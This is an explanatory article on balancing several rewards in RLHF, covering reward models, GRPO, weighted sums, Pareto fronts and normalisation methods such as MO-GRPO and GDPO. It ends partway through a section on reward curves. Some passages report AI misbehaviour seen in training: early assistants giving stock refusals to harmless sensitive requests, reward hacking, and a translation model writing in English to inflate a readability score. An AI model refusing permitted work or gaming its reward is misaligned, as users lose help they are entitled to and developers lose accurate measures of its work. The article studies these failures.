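# Balancing several objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models

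## What does it mean to train on several rewards at once?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that score highly on a reward learned from human preferences. Developers apply it to a model that has already learned to predict text, and it is a large part of how they turn that model into an assistant. People expect an assistant to answer helpfully, refuse dangerous requests, get its facts right and stop at a reasonable length. It is hard to capture all of these qualities in one reward, so developers often train on several at once. The training algorithm still needs a single number for each response, so they combine the rewards, usually as a weighted sum.

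Training on a combined score can improve some objectives while making another worse, which is called interference. The combined score can still rise when this happens. Whether interference is a fault depends on the developer's goals, which are not always stated.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) splits RLHF into two problems. The developer first infers a reward that would explain people's judgements of a model's outputs, then trains the model to get more of that reward. The reward is inferred because some aims are hard to specify directly. For example, it is very hard to write down criteria for how funny a reply is, but most people can say which of two replies is funnier. This approach assumes that a numerical score can represent what people want and that a neural network can approximate that score.

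The raw material is a set of preference pairs. A model writes two responses to the same prompt and an annotator picks the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a network that gives any response a numerical score, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means that annotators should prefer response A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting the reward model means making the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

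$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning response, $y_l$ the losing one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between two scores enters the loss. Add 5 to every score and nothing changes, so a score of 3 means nothing until one knows what other responses got.

Next comes the training of the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The usual objective is

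$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. Averaged over responses, the logarithm gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty discourages the policy from producing kinds of text that the reward model wasn't trained on and may score inaccurately. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used a very light penalty in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with a coefficient of 0.001, and suspected that they could have left it out.

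A raw score does not tell the algorithm what to do with a response. On a hard prompt 0.7 may be excellent, and on an easy one it may be the worst of the batch. So the algorithm works with the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than expected, and which sets the direction and size of the update. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm of much early RLHF work, gets its expectation from a second network that learns to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without that network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

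$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The Chinese company DeepSeek used groups of 16 when it trained its reasoning model R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a smaller example, suppose that four responses earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes the first two responses more likely and the other two less likely. (The division by the spread has odd effects when $r$ is itself a sum of several rewards.)

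### Where the separate rewards come from

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness entered the RLHF literature largely through Anthropic's 2022 project. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. To collect helpfulness data, workers asked a model for assistance and chose the more helpful of two responses. To collect harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more *harmful* response. The core dataset held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic trained one reward model on the mixture, whereas Meta later trained two for its Llama 2 models.

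A reward model that the team trained on only one of the two sets did far worse than chance on the other. If the objectives were merely unrelated, the model should guess right about half the time. Falling well below half means that what it learned about one objective led it to the wrong choices on the other.

The same conflict then showed up in the policies. Many early ones gave a stock reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues used a learned reward model to score a policy, both with 52 billion parameters, separately on red-teaming and helpfulness prompts. The policy's scores were at the very top of the range found in the comparison data on red-teaming prompts, but unremarkable on helpfulness prompts. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

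They give two reasons for this. A reply like "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. Also, because workers had always picked the worse response, the data taught the reward model what to avoid but almost nothing about how to respond skillfully to a harmful request, for example by explaining the problem and trying to talk the user out of it. The team eased the imbalance by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Its follow-up paper, *Constitutional AI*, notes that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" is harmless but completely useless.

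This conflict may come partly from small models and awkward data rather than from the objectives themselves, and Bai and colleagues have some evidence on size. When they multiplied the weight on harmlessness comparisons in the reward model's loss by ten, helpfulness accuracy dropped 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters and only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Mixing in a third skill, judging summaries, did not hurt large reward models' performance. So having several objectives does not by itself create a conflict, and larger reward models seem better at applying the right standard to each request. A larger policy may not remove the conflict, though. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*'s (2026) comparison of models under one safety-training setup, higher-capacity models responded much better to permissible requests but showed a trade-off in refusing harmful ones.

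Since then, more kinds of reward have come into use. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) distinguishes rule-based rewards from learned reward models. A rule-based reward is a score computed by a program, which might check whether the final answer matches the reference or whether the tests pass. It takes little compute and always gives the same response the same score. A learned reward model is an approximation, and training can exploit its errors, but it can score qualities such as helpfulness, for which it is usually impossible to write a program.

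DeepSeek-R1 was trained with both rule-based rewards and reward models. On mathematics, coding and logic prompts, it received equally weighted rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. On general prompts, either a helpfulness or a safety reward model scored its responses. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". On all prompts, DeepSeek added a rule-based reward equal to the proportion of words in the model's written reasoning that were in the target language.

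In that design, each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, so its response receives only one of those two rewards. The accuracy and language consistency rewards are added together for the same response, whereas helpfulness and safety are combined only through their opposing effects on the policy's parameters. No formula contains a weight that balances helpfulness against safety. The number of prompts in each set acts much like a weight, which is why changing the prompt mix helped at Anthropic.

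In work from 2026, a language model acts as judge and scores a response against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the rubric reward as a weighted sum over criteria, so the combined score can be a sum of sums. For example, in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on training agents that write research reports, the judge marks each criterion from 0 to 4. The weighted average of these marks is combined with separate rewards for format, citation quality and tool use, and the rubric gets the largest weight. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) similarly combines rubric scores with a global score and checks run as code.

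### The weighted sum and the Pareto front

With $k$ rewards, the combined score of a response is

$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \dots + w_k r_k(x,y)$$

where the weights $w_i$ are zero or positive and by convention add up to 1. The algorithm computes its advantage from $R$ in the simplest setup, so a response that gains 0.3 on helpfulness and loses 0.3 on harmlessness looks, at equal weights, exactly like one that changed neither.

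Comparing policies without weighting the objectives requires the idea of dominance. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) gives the usual definition, under which one policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front, where no objective can improve without another getting worse. Here are four invented policies, with average scores between 0 and 1.

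| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Combined, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Combined, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.78 | Yes |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Yes |
| C | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.42 | Yes |
| D | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 | No, B dominates it |

Equal weights select B. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 select A, and reversing them selects C. No weights select D, because B scores higher on both objectives. More generally, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) note in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that any policy maximising a weighted sum with all weights positive must lie on the front, because a policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. If a weight is zero, the policy may not lie on the front, because it may be possible to improve the ignored objective without making the others worse.

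A policy that no other policy dominates may still not be selected by any choice of weights. If B scored only 0.55 on both objectives, nothing in the table would dominate it, but no weights would select it, since A and C reach 0.60 even at equal weights. (A policy that picked at random between A's and C's answers would average 0.60 on both objectives, so a gap like this reflects what training can reach more than what is possible in principle.) A developer who wants a balanced policy may therefore find that adjusting the weights makes the result jump from one extreme to the other. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows something similar in a toy task without a language model, where an agent earns programmed rewards for catching fish or gathering wood. The researchers ran PPO on weighted sums, with weights ranging from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1, and one objective dominated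 the solutions. They were promoting a rival method and the task is tiny, so the result illustrates the possibility but is weak evidence of how often large models have this problem.

Nobody knows the true front for a real language model. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups* that a better starting model, better data or better settings could push it outwards, so the front only has meaning relative to a given training procedure.

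### What "favouring" an objective can mean

Suppose harmlessness rises throughout a run and helpfulness stays flat. "Training favoured harmlessness" could then describe several quite different situations.

A developer may deliberately accept a fall in one objective. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes a reward that sets explicit values for safety and compliance. Responses are scored by a guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe. On a harmful prompt, a safe response earns 1.5. On a merely sensitive prompt, a safe response earns 0.5, and complying with the request earns a further 1.0. If the parts simply add, safely refusing a sensitive request earns a third as much as safely answering it. Tests showed that DeepSeek's language-consistency reward slightly lowered R1's performance, but the company kept it because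 people prefer reasoning they can read.

Differences in scale can unintentionally give one reward more influence than another. Suppose two rewards each have a weight of 0.5. One is a rule-based check that gives 0 or 1, and the other comes from a reward model whose scores for responses to a given prompt run from −4 to 4. The check can change the combined score by at most half a point, while the reward model can change it by four, so the policy learns mainly from the reward model. Overlap between rewards has a similar effect. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model with 8 billion parameters that scores 19 objectives, and found that most of them correlated strongly with verbosity. Adding up such scores rewards length many times over. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from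 each objective until the correlation disappeared.

Even with sensible weights and matching scales, training can also favor some objectives because they are quicker to learn. Anthropic's early policies showed that refusing is easier to learn than helping. Once a policy refuses nearly every sensitive question, it produces almost no helpful answers to compare with its refusals, so it presumably recovers slowly. The balance also depends on when each reward is introduced. DeepSeek used its preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training on them risked reward hacking, where the policy finds ways to score well without answering better. Starting them earlier or later would probably have produced a different balance with the same weights.

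These situations can look identical in the final scores. They call for different responses, and in the first case perhaps for none.

### Why no balance is neutral

Giving rewards equal weights only means something once their units are fixed, because multiplying a reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten. A reward for brevity and a reward for safety have no natural unit in common. Rescaling every reward to the same spread doesn't solve this, because equal weights then treat a typical difference in brevity as mattering as much as a typical difference in safety, which hardly anyone believes about, say, a medical assistant.

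In the table, B looks balanced because its two numbers match, but they match because of how somebody scaled them. The definition of dominance rules out only D and does not rank A, B and C. If training ends at D when it could have reached B, anyone who cares about the two objectives has reason to object. If training moves from B to A, that is interference, but we can call it a failure only after stating how much harmlessness we would give up for a gain in helpfulness.

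A fixed set of weights may also be wrong for some prompts even if it is right on average. Wang and colleagues argue that safety should count heavily when a prompt is likely to elicit dangerous content and very little when it asks for help with mathematics, so they trained a small network to set the weights for each prompt. That network also learns from human comparisons, so it reflects the preferences of the people who made them, and people often disagree. In Anthropic's project, the company's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Rame and colleagues object that fixing the trade-off before training leaves the choice to engineers and makes it harder for anyone else to see.

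An ordinary weighted sum of rewards yields one compromise policy, and a different balance needs another training run. An alternative is to train for a range of policies and choose among them later. For a "rewarded soup", Rame and colleagues train one copy of the model per reward, all from the same starting point, and then average the copies' parameters, $\theta = \lambda\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\theta_2$. Varying $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 changes the balance without further training. They tested this on summarisation with LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and two learned reward models, and the soups came close to a series of separately weighted runs. On a measure of the area between the front (the best trade-offs each method achieved) and an ideal point, where lower is better, the soups scored 0.367 against 0.340 on news articles and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts. Other researchers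 train a single policy that takes the desired balance as part of its input. He and colleagues put the weights in front of the prompt as numbers, and Lee and colleagues put them in words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Using learned rewards, Lee and colleagues found that training mostly on even splits was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness but collapsed the range of trade-offs between humour and helpfulness. With any of these methods, somebody still has to pick the balance, but the user can now do so.

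## How do the scale and spread of rewards decide which one drives training?

People usually set the balance between objectives by weighting their rewards, but a reward's influence also depends on its scale. Under GRPO, the relevant scale is the reward's spread, meaning its standard deviation across the responses to one prompt, because a reward can affect the update only if those responses score differently on it.

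### Influence follows spread

Suppose that two rewards are uncorrelated, have spreads $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and enter the combined score at equal weight. Neither subtracting the group's mean nor dividing by its standard deviation changes how the total correlates with anything else, so the correlation between the first reward and the advantage $A$ is

$$\text{Corr}(r_1, A) = \frac{\text{Cov}(r_1,\, r_1 + r_2)}{\sigma_1 \sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}} = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}$$

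The last step works because the covariance of $r_1$ with itself is $\sigma_1^2$ and its covariance with $r_2$ is zero. With spreads of 1 and 0.1, the correlations are about 0.995 for the first reward and 0.10 for the second. Squaring them shows that the first reward accounts for 99% of the variance in the advantages. A weight multiplies a reward's spread, so the second reward would need ten times the weight of the first to contribute as much variance.

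A correlation of 0.10 is still positive, so the second reward should creep upwards. It can fall if the two rewards conflict. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive a general formula that allows for correlated rewards. For two rewards with correlation $\rho$ it becomes

$$\text{Corr}(r_2, A) = \frac{\sigma_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}}$$

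With the same spreads and $\rho = -0.5$, this comes to −0.42. Responses that do better on the second reward tend to get lower advantages, so training pushes that reward down. The value is negative whenever $\rho$ is below $-\sigma_2/\sigma_1$, which is −0.1 here, so even a mild conflict between the rewards can cause this.

Spread depends on the policy's current responses as well as on the reward. A format check that gives 0 or 1 has a spread of 0.5 when half the responses pass and no spread once they all do. The balance between rewards can therefore shift during a run even if their weights stay fixed.

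### Equalising the spreads

The obvious remedy is to give every reward the same spread before adding them. MO-GRPO (Multi-Objective GRPO) does this within each group of $G$ responses:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_i^{(k)} - \text{mean}(r^{(k)}_1,\dots,r^{(k)}_G)}{\text{std}(r^{(k)}_1,\dots,r^{(k)}_G)}$$

When each reward is divided by its standard deviation before the rewards are added with equal weights, its units don't matter, because multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies its standard deviation by ten. If the $K$ rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, or 0.71 when there are two. If two rewards have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, each has a correlation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with the advantage, so neither can dominate.

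Ichihara and colleagues first compared GRPO with MO-GRPO on a toy problem without a language model. A small network chose among 50 options, each with a hidden value. Three programmed rewards each equalled that value plus noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and a tenth of the first reward was then subtracted from the second. On average, all three rewards are highest for the same option, so the difficulty comes from noise rather than conflict between the rewards. GRPO's advantages mostly reflected the noisiest reward, and over five random seeds MO-GRPO found a better policy sooner.

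In experiments closer to real use, the team trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and the other was jReadability, a rule-based score for how easy Japanese text is to read. Readability had the larger spread in the training run they plotted. As the derivation predicts, GRPO raised readability at the expense of accuracy. Llama's readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its BLEURT score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Some of its outputs were in English, which avoids difficult Japanese words. With MO-GRPO, the same model reached 0.69 on readability and 0.66 on BLEURT.

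GPT-4o-mini, rather than human judges, then compared the trained models with their starting versions. Llama won 35.6% of comparisons after GRPO and 68.8% after MO-GRPO. Qwen won 88.8% after MO-GRPO even though its BLEURT score had not moved and its readability had gained only 0.01, so GPT-4o-mini's preference presumably reflected something that neither reward measured.

Fixing the faulty reward worked about as well as rebalancing the rewards with MO-GRPO. When Llama was asked to translate into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs after GRPO training were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for text in the wrong language, which cut the GRPO figure to 1.2% and raised GRPO's win rate from 33.2% to 71.5%. MO-GRPO's win rate was 71.7% without the penalty and 74.0% with it.

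Equalizing the spreads of conflicting rewards can also leave both scores almost unchanged. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which tends to score long answers higher, with a rule-based reward for staying near a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's reward model score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended close to the starting scores, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome because both rewards matter and they conflict, but a developer willing to accept some loss of length control for better answers might consider the training wasted.

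They also measured each reward's mean and spread once, on older translation data, and kept those numbers fixed throughout training. This prevented the lopsided behaviour almost as well. Having a reasonable scale seems to matter more than recalculating it for every group, although fixed statistics can become inaccurate when the data change.

### What GRPO loses by summing first

*GDPO* (2026), from a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA, arrives at nearly the same method from a different complaint. Its argument is that GRPO gives the same advantages to groups of responses that ought to produce different updates. Suppose that there are two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the responses' totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071. It gives exactly the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, although the better response has now earned both rewards. (The team's code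 divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when it computes the standard deviation, hence 0.7071 where the earlier formula would give 1.)

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) works in three steps. It first normalises each reward within the group:

$$A_i^{(k)} = \frac{r_i^{(k)} - \text{mean}(r^{(k)}_1,\dots,r^{(k)}_G)}{\text{std}(r^{(k)}_1,\dots,r^{(k)}_G) + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$, which is 0.0001 in the code, prevents division by zero. GDPO then takes the weighted sum of the results, and finally normalises that sum over the whole batch of prompts:

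$$S_i = \sum_{k} w_k A_i^{(k)}, \qquad A_i = \frac{S_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(S) + \epsilon}$$

The first two steps are MO-GRPO with weights added. The batch step stops the advantages from growing as a developer adds rewards, and some of the team's runs failed to converge without it. The table omits this step because it doesn't affect which groups get the same advantages. NVIDIA's project page, *DLER GDPO*, gives the values for the group with totals of 0 and 1 and the group with totals of 0 and 2. The other rows follow from the same formulas with equal weights.

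| Rewards of response 1 | Rewards of response 2 | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0, 1 | −0.7071, +0.7071 | −0.7071, +0.7071 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0, 2 | −0.7071, +0.7071 | −1.4142, +1.4142 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1, 2 | −0.7071, +0.7071 | −0.7071, +0.7071 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GRPO loses information in two ways. Dividing by the total's standard deviation erases the difference between a lead of one point and a lead of two. Summing the rewards erases the difference between responses that reach the same total in different ways. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that this second loss of information happens for any number of rewards. GDPO restores the size of the lead in the second row but doesn't help in the last row, where each response earns the reward that the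 other misses.

This problem occurs in one of the paper's own examples, where three responses earn $r_1 = (1, 1, 0)$ and $r_2 = (0, 0, 1)$. Every total is 1, so GRPO provides no learning signal. Normalising the first reward gives (0.577, 0.577, −1.155) and normalising the second gives (−0.577, −0.577, 1.155). At equal weights these add up to zero for every response, contrary to the paper's text, so GDPO provides no learning signal either. Unequal weights would separate the responses under either method. The lay summary of *GDPO* on the ICML website uses a similar example, in which GRPO gives identical scores to an accurate but verbose response and a brief but wrong one. If those are the only two responses in the group and the weights are equal, GDPO also scores them identically.

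In a larger group, GDPO can separate such responses, though not always in the desired order. If the group also includes a response that is both accurate and brief, and another that is brief but wrong, GRPO gives +1.5 to the accurate and brief response and −0.5 to each of the others. GDPO gives −0.63 to the accurate but verbose response and −0.37 to each of the brief but wrong ones. The verbose response is penalized more than the wrong ones because it is the only verbose response in the group, which makes the spread of the brevity reward smaller than that of the accuracy reward.

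### Results on tool calls and mathematics

All of *GDPO*'s experiments use rule-based rewards and models with at most 7 billion parameters. The tool-calling experiments train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for 100 steps, sampling four responses per prompt. The format reward is 0 or 1, depending on whether the required fields appear in order. The correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and values match a reference. The results are averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use.

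| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Before this training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Before this training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO scores higher at both model sizes, but its lead on format is only 0.6 points for the larger model, and the benchmark figures have no error bars.

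Leaving out the division restores the difference between a group with totals of 0 and 1 and a group with totals of 0 and 2, so format should have improved if losing that difference were the only problem. But none of the five runs learned the format (0%), while the correctness reward in training rose about as high as with GDPO. One likely reason is the difference in scale. Without the division, a group that differs only in format produces advantages of less than one point, whereas a group that differs in correctness can produce advantages of several points. Dividing by the standard deviation brings the advantages in both kinds of group to the same scale. Leaving out the division doesn't always have this effect, though. In Ichihara and colleagues' tests on Japanese translation, GRPO without the division overdid readability less than ordinary GRPO did.

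For mathematics, the team trained two DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 500 steps, with 16 responses per problem. One reward was 1 for a correct final answer, and the other was 1 for a response within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The table gives accuracy in percent on five benchmarks.

| Model | Training | MATH | AIME | AMC | Minerva | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
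| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Before this training | 84.3 | 29.8 | 62.0 | 38.4 | 44.1 |
| | GRPO | 83.6 | 23.1 | 64.5 | 43.5 | 44.3 |
| | GDPO | 86.2 | 29.4 | 69.0 | 44.0 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Before this training | 93.6 | 55.4 | 82.9 | 49.8 | 58.2 |
| | GRPO | 94.1 | 50.2 | 83.8 | 53.2 | 60.2 |
| | GDPO | 93.9 | 53.1 | 84.0 | 53.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | Before this training | 94.6 | 63.7 | 84.5 | 50.7 | 65.7 |
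| | GRPO | 93.9 | 54.6 | 85.2 | 52.4 | 66.8 |
| | GDPO | 93.9 | 56.9 | 84.3 | 51.9 | 67.5 |

The abstract claims that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO" in all settings. GDPO is more accurate in ten of these fifteen comparisons, ties in one and is less accurate in four: MATH and Olympiad for the 7B model, and AMC and Minerva for Qwen3. Its lead in accuracy is clearest for the smallest model. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 7B model's gain of nearly 3 points there is about one problem. The evidence for GDPO is stronger on length, where it leaves fewer responses over the limit in all fifteen comparisons, for example 0.2% against GRPO's 2.1% for the 7B model on AIME. Most of the reduction comes from having a length reward at all, since 85.6% of that model's AIME responses were over the limit before training.

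Both methods also leave every model less accurate on AIME than it was before training. GDPO loses less accuracy, but keeping answers short still conflicts with solving hard problems. In the training curves, length improves first under both methods. The paper's later experiments change the reward weights or give the length reward only when the answer is correct.

On programming problems, the 7B model earned one reward for the share of tests passed and another for correct answers within the length limit. It passed more tests when trained with GDPO than with GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were within a point of each other, but training with GDPO led to fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs.

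*Two is better than one* (2026) offers some independent support. It trains Qwen2.5-1.5B on two signals, one of which measures the model's own certainty. Accuracy held steady at its peak through training when each signal was normalised separately, but peaked early and gradually fell when the signals were simply added together.

### The price of equal spread

Rescaling a reward with a small spread is harmless if the spread is small because of the choice of units. But if it is small because the responses hardly differ, rescaling turns a minor difference into a major one.

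Suppose that 16 responses each receive a reward of 0 or 1 and only one succeeds. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the successful response gets an advantage of $0.9375/0.25 = 3.75$ and the other fifteen get −0.25 each. If eight had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of 0.97. Under GDPO, the lone success contributes more to the advantage than a score three standard deviations above average on another reward of equal weight. Under GRPO, adding an uncorrelated reward with a standard deviation of 1 would raise the total's standard deviation to about 1.03, and the lone success would contribute only about 0.91.

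The amplification helps when the lone success is the first response to solve a hard problem, because the developer wants a large update then. But if a faulty check passed a wrong response, training reinforces the mistake almost four times as strongly as usual.

Normalising also amplifies the noise in learned rewards as responses become more alike. Suppose a reward model's scores have random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true differences between responses also have a standard deviation of 0.1, noise makes up half of the variance in the scores. Once training has made the responses more alike and the true standard deviation has fallen to 0.02, noise makes up 96%, but normalising still stretches the scores to a standard deviation of 1. The constant $\epsilon$ does little to prevent this, since a reward with a spread of only 0.001 would still be stretched to 0.91.

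GRPO has this weakness too. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error in GRPO's estimate of the update, and the bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's reward. When several rewards are summed, though, larger differences in the other rewards usually outweigh noise in a nearly constant one, whereas GDPO scales that noise up to the same size as the other rewards. GRPO does worse than GDPO when conflicting rewards nearly cancel in the total. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that this can leave a tiny standard deviation to divide by. If two responses earn 0.70 + 0.30 and 0.31 + 0.70, their totals are 1.00 and 1.01, and GRPO turns that 0.01 difference into advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071. With only these two responses and equal weights, GDPO would give both an advantage of about zero before the batch step.

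The weights therefore mean something different under GDPO. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that for each prompt GDPO in effect multiplies each raw reward by $w_k/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is that reward's spread on the prompt. Equal weights therefore produce a different trade-off between the raw rewards on every prompt. They add that this matters mainly for continuous rewards. With 0-or-1 rewards and four responses, the spread is either 0.50 or 0.58 whenever it isn't zero. With 16 responses it runs from 0.25 to 0.52, still only a factor of two. The spread of reward-model scores can be arbitrarily close to zero, which is a reason for caution about applying *GDPO*'s results to preference training.

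Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence can be wrong when some objectives matter more or some reward models are less reliable. *What Broke & Why* reports training logs in which all four variants of separate normalisation failed to beat a baseline with a single score. It concludes that the plain version failed because normalising five rewards separately diluted the signal from correctness, and it recommends granting the secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. The logs are weak evidence because one variant was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory, so some of the failures may have had little to do with normalisation.

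### Rewards that cancel or overlap

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, object that GDPO still adds everything into one number at the end, so a response with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative one on another can end up near zero. Their remedy is to discard such responses. The strict version removes every response whose advantages have opposite signs. A milder version computes how much of the signal survives the addition,

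$$\frac{\left|\sum_k w_k A_i^{(k)}\right|}{\sum_k \left|w_k A_i^{(k)}\right| + \epsilon}$$

and keeps the response only if the ratio is above a threshold. Advantages of +1.0 and −0.8 at equal weights give about 0.11. In the group of four described earlier, the strict rule would keep only the response that is both accurate and brief. GD²PO also shrinks the update for prompts where few responses survive. The policy then learns from responses that are good or bad all round, and it learns little about how to trade one quality for another.

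Liu and colleagues report that GD²PO beats both GRPO and GDPO on tool calling and on balancing helpfulness with safety. But in a run that *GPDPO* (2026) presents as representative, GD²PO's correctness reward averaged 1.404 over steps 151 to 200, below 1.424 for ordinary GRPO and 1.626 for GPDPO, which learns from pairs of responses in which one is better on at least one reward and worse on none. Each paper reports that its own method is best, and neither method has been compared independently.

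Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues also criticise GDPO, arguing in *GEOMA* that it counts redundant objectives twice because it treats rewards as independent. If three normalised rewards have equal weight, and two are correlated at 0.9 while the third is uncorrelated with either, the general formula in *MO-GRPO* gives a correlation with the advantage of 0.87 for each of the overlapping rewards and 0.46 for the third. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) measured the correlations that remain under GDPO and found them far from negligible, particularly in programming, general writing and mathematics.

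Olaleye and colleagues tested a correction called whitening, which removes correlations between the normalised rewards before applying the weights. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on tool calling with rule-based rewards. With three rewards, their method reached a training reward 3.8% higher than GDPO's and was ahead in all seven pairs of runs. With four, it was 3.9% higher across three pairs. On held-out tasks, however, its accuracy was slightly lower than GDPO's with three rewards, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 0.03 lower with four. With two rewards, GDPO did better even in training. The method also measures each reward's spread over the whole batch instead of for each prompt, and a small control experiment weakly suggests that this change, not the whitening, explains why it did worse with two rewards.

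Whitening can also make training penalize what a reward was meant to encourage. If two rewards have weights $a > b$ and a correlation above $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$, whitening gives the reward with weight $b$ a negative effective weight. For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics run with those weights, the accuracy and format rewards were almost perfectly correlated, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

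## What do reward curves reveal, and what can they hide?

A reward curve plots the average reward for one objective against training steps. A curve of the combined score can hide a loss on one objective, because gains on others can offset it.

### One objective at a time

Suppose two rewards, each between 0 and 1, add up to 1.0 at the start of training and 1.3 at the end. Both may have risen by 0.15. But the totals would be the same if reward A had risen from 0.4 to 0.9 and reward B had fallen from 0.6 to 0.4.

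| Step | Reward A | Reward B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.25 |
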